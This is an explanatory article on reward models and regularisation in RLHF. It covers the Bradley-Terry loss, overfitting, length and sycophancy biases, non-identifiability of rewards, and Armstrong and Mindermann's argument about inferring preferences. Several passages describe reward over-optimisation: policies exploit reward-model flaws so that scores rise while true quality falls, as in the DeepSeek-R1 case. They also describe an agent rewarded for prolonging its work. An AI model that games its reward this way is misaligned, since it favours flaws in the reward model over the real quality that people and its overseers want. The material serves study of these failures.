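# Complexity penalties and regularisation for large reward and preference models

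## What is a reward model, and when is it too flexible?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and produces a single score estimating how highly people would rate the response. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train another AI system, called the policy, or to select among the policy's outputs. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

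Reward models often have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and far fewer judgements to learn from. Many settings of those parameters fit the judgements equally well but give different scores to responses that nobody has judged. Regularisation refers to methods that limit this freedom. A common form is the complexity penalty, a term in the training objective that penalises flexibility.

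### How comparisons become a score

Most of the data are comparisons because people pick the better of two responses more easily than they write an ideal one (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). Collecting comparisons still takes a good deal of work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered about 40,000 of them. Three to five annotators read each pair, rated their preference on a six-point scale from "first response much better" to "second response much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The team removed any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it kept the three annotations that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged the three scores and rounded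 the result. The team kept ties in the published dataset but did not use them in training.

The network starts as a pretrained language model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers replace the model's last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with a scalar head, a linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number. This number, r(x, y), is the score the network gives to response y on prompt x.

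To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Setting p equal to e^r, so that scores can take any value, gives

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends on the gap alone, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. With y⁺ for the response that annotators preferred and y⁻ for the other, the training loss on one comparison is

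loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, and annotators preferred the first. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 nats. If they had preferred the second, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17 nats. Each training step adjusts the parameters to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The gradient is proportional to one minus the probability assigned to the annotators' choice, so the factor is 0.31 if they preferred the first answer and 0.69 if they preferred the second.

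When the gap widens to 3, the loss falls to about 0.05, and at 6 it is about 0.002. The loss never reaches zero, so a network that has already fitted a label can always lower it a little more by widening the gap. Much of the case for penalties starts from this fact.

### Two uses of "preference model"

"Preference model" has two meanings in the literature, one of which is an assumed rule for how people choose, such as Bradley-Terry. Other rules include one derived from Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the field adopted Bradley-Terry largely on heuristic grounds, and that picking the best of several responses requires only that their scores be in the right order. A plain classifier that treats preferred responses as positive examples and rejected ones as negative can also recover that order, and often does better than Bradley-Terry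 when the annotations are noisy.

A network can also predict choices directly. It may read both responses together and output a probability without scoring either one. Such a network is more flexible than one that scores each response separately, because it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no set of single scores can reproduce. The terminology is loose, and Wang and colleagues treat "preference model" and "reward model" as synonyms in the WorldPM paper. It is clearer to call anything that gives the probability of one response beating another a preference model, whether or not it uses scores, and to keep "reward model" for a network that scores a single response. A reward model combined with the Bradley-Terry rule is then one kind of preference model.

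### Parameters against data

It is hard to tell how far parameters outnumber judgements in leading laboratories' reward models, because the laboratories seldom publish the size of the models or the number of comparisons used to train them. Lambert describes cutting-edge work in the area as "often hidden within large technology companies". *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is a partial exception, as it describes how the company built the reward model that scored helpfulness during R1's training. That reward model has the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters (37 billion of them active on any one token), plus a scalar head. Its 66,000 labelled pairs came from another of the company's language models, not from people.

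*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists several open models, including INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters, and InternLM2-7B-Reward. *RRC* (2026) and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) show that small datasets are still normal this year. By contrast, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight fairly small models on 26 million pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The ratios in the last column come from simple division.

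| Reward model | Parameters | Training pairs | Parameters per pair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 helpfulness model | 671 billion | 66,000 | 10 million | DeepSeek-AI |
| HelpSteer3 models | 70 billion | at most 40,476 | 1.7 million | Wang and colleagues |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | about 80,000 | 880,000 | *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* |
| Ordinal reward model, largest | 72 billion | 130,000 | 550,000 | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* |
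| RRC baseline, larger size | 8 billion | 40,500 | 200,000 | *RRC* |
| WorldPM, largest | 72 billion | about 15 million | 4,800 | Wang and colleagues |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | over 2.4 million | 2,900 | *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, largest | 8 billion | 26 million | 310 | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 0.6 billion | 26 million | 23 | Liu and colleagues |

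The direction of one comparison carries at most one bit, so DeepSeek's 66,000 labels provide at most about eight kilobytes of information for fitting 671 billion parameters. The larger datasets reach their size by using a looser definition of human judgement. WorldPM takes its pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and most of the Skywork labels come from language models that follow examples checked by people.

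Counting parameters overstates the danger, however. Pretraining has already set nearly all of them to useful values, and a single pass over a small dataset moves them only so far. Nor do larger models do worse. In the WorldPM experiments, test loss on deliberately deceptive responses fell steadily as the data grew, at every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and on questions with objective answers the larger models improved on more of the tests. (On tests of subjective preference, there was no clear trend with size.)

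More and better training data may also improve a reward model where modifying the loss does not. Liu and colleagues used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks. INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 80,000 pairs, averaged 73.8. They also compared several 27-billion-parameter reward models built on Google's Gemma and found that every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original, though they caution that this holds for that one family. They also stress that benchmark accuracy is an imperfect guide to how a reward model behaves in use. Still, anyone proposing a new penalty ought to show that it helps more than spending the same effort on labels.

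### Overfitting, false cues and over-optimisation

People use "too flexible" to describe three different failures of a reward model, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The textbook case of a reward model being too flexible is overfitting the labels. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on a hundred pairs that all differ in the same respect. A model that cannot tell the pairs apart settles on a reward gap of about 0.85, which correctly predicts a 70 per cent majority. A more flexible network can recognise each of the thirty dissenting pairs by some accident of wording. Because a wider gap then always lowers the loss, training pushes its predictions on all hundred pairs towards certainty. The loss on new comparisons rises while the training loss keeps falling. Developers usually take the blunt precaution of stopping after one pass through the data. Lambert calls this the most common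 practice, and DeepSeek-AI, the WorldPM team and the *RRC* experiments all used it.

Testing on fresh comparisons does not expose a false cue, which is a feature that predicts the labels but is not itself quality. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators tend to choose longer responses. A reward model that favours length will therefore score well on held-out pairs from the same source, which have the same skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared model and human preferences for length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people.

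The underlying problem is that a preference label records which response the annotator chose but not why. NVIDIA's annotators did write reasons, but the Bradley-Terry loss cannot use them. Even an inflexible reward model can fail this way. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with explicit coefficients on a rubric of named traits, which is far more constrained than an ordinary neural network. The labels came from language models instructed to follow the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, which expressly discourages sycophancy. The coefficient on sycophancy was still positive when Google's Gemma supplied the labels, though it was near zero with Qwen and negative with GPT-OSS. The bias came from the labels, and the small model reproduced it. The rubric let the researchers see the coefficient and correct it.

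Length is partly a valid cue. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often like detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and preference may well not be zero. Anyone designing a length penalty therefore has to decide how much of the preference for longer answers to keep.

Over-optimisation is the point at which raising the reward model's score further lowers true quality, and it appears only when responses are selected, or the policy is trained, to increase that score. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. That response wins partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. If sixteen candidates were equally good, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the winner's score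 would overstate its quality by about 1.8 standard deviations of the error on average. With a thousand candidates, it would do so by about 3.2. Reinforcement learning optimises the score more strongly because it changes the policy itself, and can lead it to produce kinds of response that no annotator compared.

The standard way to restrain the policy is a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which discourages it from moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence. To compute the divergence, take the natural logarithm of each response's current probability divided by its starting probability, then average over the policy's own responses. A response that is now twenty times as likely as at the start contributes about 3 nats. The penalty restrains the policy but does not correct the reward model's flaws.

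DeepSeek-AI's experience shows how separate these problems are. Its team trained the helpfulness model for a single pass to limit overfitting, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the model would not rely on length, the best-known cue. Over-optimisation still occurred, with the reward rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, declined. The team therefore limited its use of reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, and used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks. This is one published case and not a controlled experiment. Measured curves of score against quality give firmer evidence on whether a better-regularised reward model helps.

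### The penalised objective

Nearly all the penalties in use fit one formula. Over a dataset of comparisons numbered by i, training minimises

J(θ) = Σᵢ −log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) + λ Ω(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, Ω is the penalty and λ sets its strength. Ω might be the squared size of the parameters, the size of the scores, or the reliance of the score on some internal feature.

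The formula has a second reading. Suppose that before seeing any data one holds a prior, a probability distribution p(θ) over parameter settings. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data D, and taking logarithms turns its product into a sum:

−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + constant

= J(θ) + constant, if p(θ) is proportional to e^(−λΩ(θ)).

The second line holds because the Bradley-Terry losses sum to −log p(D | θ) when the comparisons are independent given the scores. Minimising the penalised loss therefore finds the most probable parameters given the data and that prior. If Ω is half the sum of squared parameters, the prior on each parameter is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, so a larger λ corresponds to a stronger expectation that parameters are small.

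As a toy example, suppose the only parameter is the gap m, ten comparisons all go the same way, and the penalty is m²/2 with λ = 1. Without the penalty, the best gap is infinite and the predicted probability is 100 per cent. With it, the best gap is about 1.63 and the probability is 84 per cent. After a thousand unanimous comparisons, these rise to about 5.2 and 99.5 per cent, so the prior has less influence as evidence accumulates. This happens because the loss is summed over comparisons. Much training code averages the loss instead, and keeping λ fixed is then equivalent to using a prior that tightens as the dataset grows.

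The equivalence is exact, but it gives only one setting of the parameters and doesn't show how many others would have done nearly as well. It also doesn't determine λ, since hardly anyone has prior beliefs about an individual weight in a network of 70 billion. In practice, developers try several values and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. This is a sound way to control overfitting, but it doesn't protect against a preference for length. The held-out comparisons favour long answers as much as the training set does, so a λ that suppressed this preference would have a higher held-out loss.

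## What do preference data leave undetermined, and does simplicity settle it?

Held-out comparisons can rank two reward models only if the models predict different choices. Parameters or rewards that differ but predict the same data are non-identifiable, and no amount of that data will separate them. This problem affects the scores, the weights that produce them, and the rewards for responses unlike any in the training set. A complexity penalty still selects one candidate because it ranks them by something other than fit. That selection sometimes has no practical effect, but it can also determine what the policy learns to do.

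### A free constant for each prompt

The constant that Bradley-Terry leaves free can differ between prompts, because adding any amount c(x) to all the scores for prompt x does not change the differences between them.

Two reward models can assign different scores and still be indistinguishable from the choices of annotators who only compare answers to the same question. For example, one model scores two answers to a medical question at 1.2 and 0.4, and two answers to a coding question at 0.9 and −0.1. Another scores the medical answers at 6.2 and 5.4 and gives the coding answers the same scores as the first model. Both models give the first medical answer a 69 per cent chance of being preferred to the second, and the first coding answer a 73 per cent chance.

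The difference doesn't affect best-of-N, since the same answer ranks first under both models. It also doesn't change the best KL-penalised policy, because every response to the prompt gains the same bonus. It does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. A filter that keeps answers scoring above 3 would keep both medical answers under the second model and no answers under the first. Developers who need comparable scores can add a centring penalty, which fixes the constant by convention.

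### Different weights, same scores

A network that multiplies its input x by one weight, a, and then by another, b, computes 6x when a = 2 and b = 3. It also computes 6x when a = 1 and b = 6, or with any other pair whose product is 6. No data could favour one of these pairs over another, because they all give the same score to every input.

Larger networks have many more ways to change their parameters without changing their output. Many contain ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. So does swapping two units in a layer along with their weights, since 3·max(0, 2x) + 1·max(0, 5x) is the same sum in either order. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2567 orderings. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a network by learning a product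 BA of two small matrices for each chosen layer, and (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix M. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, so each adapted layer has 256 independent directions in which its parameters can move without changing any score.

A penalty on squared size distinguishes between these settings. In the two-weight network, a² + b² is 13 for the pair 2 and 3, 37 for 1 and 6, and smallest, at 12, when both weights equal √6. Using the penalty to select a setting is safe here because all of them give the same score to every input. The redundancy is mainly a problem when measuring complexity by counting parameters, which is one difficulty for Bayesian model comparison.

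### Same predictions on the data, different ones elsewhere

Now suppose that in every training pair one answer is correct and 100 words longer, the other is wrong, and annotators choose the correct one 88 per cent of the time. That proportion corresponds to a score gap of 2. At least three reward models fit it exactly. The first gives 2 points for correctness, the second gives 2 points for every 100 words, and the third gives 1 point for correctness and 1 point for every 100 words. On a new pair where the wrong answer is 300 words longer, the three models score the correct answer 2 points higher, 6 points lower and 2 points lower than the wrong one. They therefore predict that people will prefer the correct answer 88 per cent, 0.25 per cent and 12 per cent of the time, respectively.

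More comparisons of the same kind would never distinguish these models, but a few in which the correct answer is the shorter one would. Unlike the free constant, this ambiguity can therefore be resolved with more preference data, provided someone thinks to collect the right comparisons.

A penalty also selects between the three, but the result depends on the arbitrary choice of unit for length. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared weights on correctness and length, and the gap stays at 2. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the mixed solution has the smallest penalty. In tens of words, length supplies 99 per cent of the gap, because a larger number needs a smaller weight to produce the same gap. In thousands of words, correctness supplies 99 per cent. The data, the predictions on that data and the penalty formula are the same each time. In a neural network, how strongly pretraining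 has made the network represent a feature has the same effect as the choice of unit, so a penalty favours prominent features, whether or not they are the ones people care about.

### Which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out, for each common kind of data, which changes to a reward would be undetectable even with unlimited data. Their setting is broader than a single answer to a prompt. An agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward for each transition. A trajectory is a whole run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

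Two changes to the reward come up repeatedly, potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the one for the starting state. For example, if a two-step task gives rewards of 0 and then 1, a potential of 0.7 at the midpoint changes them to 0.7 and 0.3 without discounting, and the total is still 1. Comparisons of whole runs therefore cannot determine which step should get the credit. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while preserving the average. If an action leads equally often to two outcomes with reward 0, changing their rewards to +10 and −10 leaves the average the same.

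| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Any change on impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change on transitions the agent can't reach |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | All of those, multiplication by a positive constant, and possibly others |
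| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, multiplication by a positive constant, any change on unreachable transitions |
| The full policy of a noisily rational agent | Any shaping; redistribution |
| The full policy of a perfectly rational agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

The free constant c(x) is related to reward shaping. In the setting the table covers, people may compare trajectories that begin in different states, so the potential must be equal at all starting states. Annotators of language models compare two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant.

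Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones. If annotators err more often when two options are close, the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they choose each option, whereas a perfectly consistent annotator's choices show only which option is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form and on each pair appearing many times. NVIDIA's three to five annotators per pair are far too few to estimate a probability for each pair separately. In practice the reward model has to pool data from similar pairs, and the network again determines which pairs count as similar.

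Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. More formally, if f(R) is the data that a reward R would generate and g(R) is the decision someone would base on R, the ambiguity is harmless if g(R) = g(R′) whenever f(R) = f(R′). Ambiguity about the constant c(x) is therefore harmless when the decision is best-of-N, but not when it is a fixed cut-off. Skalse and colleagues find that all the data sources they studied except error-free comparisons are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

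A change of environment can undo this. Suppose the outcomes worth +10 and −10 now occur 90 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. The action's average reward is now 8 under the altered reward and still 0 under the original, although both rewards led to the same demonstrations before the change. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any average reward if its outcome probabilities have changed. The proof covers demonstrations and requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of fragments, because these determine the reward of each possible transition.

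### Three failures when rewards add up

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people compare two segments of behaviour by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The partial-return model is not identifiable in three situations.

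Even error-free annotators' rankings can leave undetermined whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win some positive amount. Annotators shown the outcomes rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. They give this same ranking whether the win is worth 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11, where it averages +0.5 rather than −0.5.

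The model also fails in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises two segments of equal length by the same amount, so the preferences don't change, but the best policy can. If each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the agent should get there as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to every step's reward, the agent should avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues saw this in their grid-world experiments, where the partial-return model performed catastrophically until they patched it. The same could happen to a language model that works in steps. If a reward model gives each step −0.2, finishing in three steps (−0.6) beats finishing in ten (−2). Another model with every score 0.5 higher fits the same single-step comparisons but makes ten steps (+3) better than three (+0.9), so a constant that best-of-N could ignore now determines whether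 the agent prolongs its work.

Comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 two steps from now is worth 2.43, more than an immediate reward of 1, while at γ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.75. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use segments of exactly one step. The missing information doesn't matter if the conversation ends after that step, because there are no later rewards to discount, but it does matter over many turns.

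Their alternative assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available. They prove that this model is identifiable, with or without noise. The proof assumes that people do judge by regret, which requires them to recognise good decisions. In their grid-based delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did and led to better policies. But for single answers to a shared prompt, the two models are equivalent, so switching to regret has no benefit for an ordinary chat reward model.

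### Can simplicity separate wants from mistakes?

All these results assume that the rule by which people choose is known. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption and asked whether a preference for simple explanations could replace it.

In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker with a strong hand against a confident Bob, and she decides to call. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two motives are exact opposites, but each explains the call equally well when combined with the matching belief.

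In general terms, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R states what the person wants, and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, errors and biases included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour reveals π and nothing more, so any pair with p(R) = π explains it perfectly.
2. For every reward function whatever, some planner completes such a pair.
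3. Several absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would recognise as correct is considerably more complex than that.

If all four are true, a preference for simplicity leads away from the correct pair.

The argument starts with an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer could not help. People probably don't have reward functions in their heads, but that objection doesn't make simplicity any more useful for settling the question. If the brain has no boundary between a reward function and everything else, somebody has to choose where to draw one.

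Any reward function fits, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π is compatible with all of them. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows what this means in practice. Whatever an AI system in this position does, some reward function that it cannot rule out makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the premise about absurd pairs with three examples, measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object (its Kolmogorov complexity). In the first, the person wants nothing and just executes π. In the second, the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what π prescribes, and does it. In the third, the person hates doing what π prescribes and always chooses what they hate most. Given any pair that fits, a few lines of code can compute its policy and convert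 it into one of these forms, so none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct pair is written as a single 0. The theorem therefore assumes a language in which the wrapping operations are short, as in any ordinary language. Other measures of simplicity do little more to identify the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well makes no difference, though for two of the three pairs the proof needs a planner that can read the program computing the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the person who wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's favours the one who wants to follow π. Requiring the reward and planner to be similarly complex excludes all three pairs but should admit hybrids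 that treat some states one way and the rest another.

If the reward R in the correct pair is replaced by −R, and the planner by one that minimises where the original maximised, the behaviour is the same. The new program is longer by two minus signs, so a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the original by about 1,000 to one if the negations added ten bits. But which version counts as the negated one depends on whether the language treats maximising or minimising as basic, and no observation can ever move the odds. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories predict exactly the same data for ever, their relative probability stays fixed and does not affect prediction. With preferences the choice matters, because an AI system that pursues −R does the reverse of what the person wants.

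### Is the correct explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd and negated pairs, given their definition of a reasonable language. They can only conjecture the last premise, because a formal proof would need a formal definition of the correct pair, and finding that definition would more or less solve the problem.

They support it with three observations. First, the correct pair has to contain much numerical detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are irrational, both across cultures and with one another, and they also disagree with their own earlier answers. Third, thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe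 for inferring motives from behaviour.

The point about numerical detail establishes less than it seems to. Human behaviour is itself enormously complex, and the correct pair might be complex only because the behaviour is. What counts is the excess. Up to small terms,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where K is the length of the shortest program, π* is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the length of the extra instructions needed to get from π* to the pair. Suppose the brain really does produce behaviour by planning, imperfectly, towards something like a reward. The shortest description of the behaviour might then be the correct pair. The extra term would be close to zero, the absurd pairs would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would find the right answer. If, on the other hand, someone had to specify a hundred biases separately, each to the nearest per cent, the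 extra instructions would take about 660 bits, and a simplicity prior would all but exclude the correct pair.

Disagreement about what is irrational is the best evidence that the extra term is large, since it suggests that people judge irrationality by standards that can't be found in the behaviour itself. The long search for a recipe is weaker evidence, because physicists also searched for a long time and simplicity has been a good guide for them. The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that simplicity reliably finds the correct pair. It is plausible but unproven that simplicity actually favours a wrong one.

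### What this means for a reward model

Reward modelling avoids the worst of this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. The Bradley-Terry model is a planner that assumes annotators aim for the response with the higher score and make more mistakes when the scores are close. Scores with the opposite sign would fit every comparison just as well if we instead assumed that annotators try to pick the response they like less. We reject those scores because nobody believes this about annotators, not because of any complexity penalty.

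However, the Bradley-Terry model does not separate what annotators want from their systematic mistakes. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 69 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.8. They may value the extra length, or they may mistake length for quality. The gap can be written as v + b, where v is real value and b is bias. Every split with v + b = 0.8 makes the same predictions. Minimising v² + b² gives v = 0.4 and b = 0.4, while penalising bias three times as heavily, with v² + 3b², gives v = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Choosing a penalty therefore means assuming how much of the preference for length is a mistake, because the comparisons contain no evidence on that.

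### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from their result that inferring preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about people's wants and errors that observation cannot supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's motives and often agree.

Psychology is one source of such assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review efforts to build human tendencies, such as impatience and risk aversion, into the planner. They report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the planner was wrong, and smaller errors as it became more accurate. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but met serious practical difficulties. Skalse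 and Abate expect any such planner to remain somewhat wrong outside very narrow domains, so it matters whether small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

Another source is a small number of labelled examples. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful case in which people label a few clear instances of bias and preference, and the system uses them to interpret everything else humans have written on the subject. Without such labels the extra text doesn't help, because a psychology paper (or an annotator's written reason for a choice) is just more behaviour to explain. In his pessimistic case, bias and preference are too entangled for a few labels to separate, so the system would go wrong on anything the labels didn't cover. He argues that anchoring, the bias at work in the social security experiment, is formally very close to a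 matter of taste. He offers no experiment to show which case is closer to the truth.

Using several kinds of feedback might reduce the number of assumptions needed. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone postpones a task but disapproves of postponing it, and their underlying wants are the same in both cases, bias must account for the difference. This works only to the extent that biases vary more than wants do between acting and approving, and Martin expects that some labels would still be necessary. Skalse and colleagues partly support the idea by proving that two data sources reduce the ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open. But they also find that most sources within one environment leave much the same things open, and that data from several environments look more promising. Their theorem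 also assumes that the rule behind each source is known, which Armstrong and Mindermann question.

One could also look at the mechanism behind Alice's choices. If she were a program that computed her chance of winning from the cards and called when it exceeded one half, her motive would be fairly clear. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that whoever inspects the program has to know what its variables stand for, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

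### Keeping every compatible reward

All of these remedies aim to narrow the candidates down to one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set of rewards compatible with the feedback, called the feasible set, and look for a decision that none of them makes disastrous. If L(r, d) is the loss from decision d when r is the true reward, they choose

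d* = the d that minimises max L(r, d), with the maximum taken over all r in the feasible set.

They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the truth. A complexity penalty makes the choice less arbitrary, but it still selects a single member and doesn't estimate the possible loss. The smallest achievable worst-case loss provides that estimate. It also extends Skalse and colleagues' yes-or-no test of whether the ambiguity is harmless by measuring how much harm the ambiguity could do.

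Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the rewards in the feasible set that minimise and maximise the difference in average return between the policies, reports the midpoint of these two extremes, and gives half the distance between them as the worst-case error. In a demonstration on a simulated road, a different Alice values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and six pieces of feedback constrain the estimates of these values. Her true preference for the first policy is 0.39. The extremes are −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports 0.2 with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred, and a method that returned a single reward would not have shown this.

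The demonstration has twelve states and three unknown numbers, and finding the extremes is tractable because returns are linear in the reward. Nobody can search the feasible set this way with billions of weights, but a small ensemble of reward models is a practical substitute for the set. Rob-ReL also treats each comparison as certain, so one mistaken label can exclude the true reward.

Guarding against the worst case can also lead a developer to select a wrong answer, as the earlier example of correctness and length shows. When the three reward models compared a correct answer with a wrong one 300 words longer, the correct answer's score minus the wrong one's was +2, −6 and −2. Choosing the correct answer risks a loss of 6 if the length model is right, while choosing the wrong answer risks a loss of only 2. The robust rule therefore selects the wrong answer because the length model has the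 most extreme scores, regardless of whether that model is credible. If one answer had been both correct and long, none of the three models would have ranked anything above it, and the ambiguity would have been harmless. A prior over the candidate models would let a developer give the length model less weight, but Lazzati and Metelli deliberately work without one.

Robustness also cannot replace an assumption about how people choose. If the planner is unknown, the feasible set contains −R whenever it contains R. The largest and smallest differences in reward between two policies are then equal and opposite, so their midpoint is zero and Rob-ReL would return no preference between any two policies, however much feedback it received.

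## What does weight decay do to a reward model?

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Like other penalties, it gives a way to choose between reward models that fit the data equally well. More basically, without a penalty there may be no best fit. When a network can fit every comparison perfectly, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum, and the scores grow for as long as training continues.

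### Why the scores grow without limit

When a network scores the preferred response higher in every training pair, statisticians call the data separable. Doubling the weights of the network's last layer then doubles the gap between the two scores in every pair, which lowers the loss on every pair. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

Preference datasets are easy to separate because annotators rarely judge the same pair many times. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with chess ratings, which also use the Bradley-Terry model. In chess, a few players play a great many games, whereas RLHF has about as many responses as comparisons. If a hundred judgements of one pair split 73 to 27, the reward gap that fits them best is about 1, but if there is only one judgement, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

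*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that a single label can badly distort a reward model's scores. In its example, three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. The single comparison with C has a 27 per cent chance of favouring C. If it does, the fitted score of C is infinitely higher than that of A, and best-of-N selects a response with a true score of 0. More data would correct this if each pair kept the same share of the comparisons, because annotators would eventually judge every pair many times. But the paper proves that for any number of comparisons above 500, some three-response problem has at least a 9 per cent chance of producing an arbitrarily high loss on new comparisons.

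They call this the root cause of both overfitting and over-optimisation. That seems too strong for over-optimisation, since a reward model can learn a preference for length from thousands of consistent labels, without any rare comparisons.

The gap grows slowly, however. If gradient descent adjusts the gap directly, starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap reaches about 4.6 after a thousand steps and 11.5 after a million. The gradient shrinks almost exponentially as the gap widens, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on when training stops.

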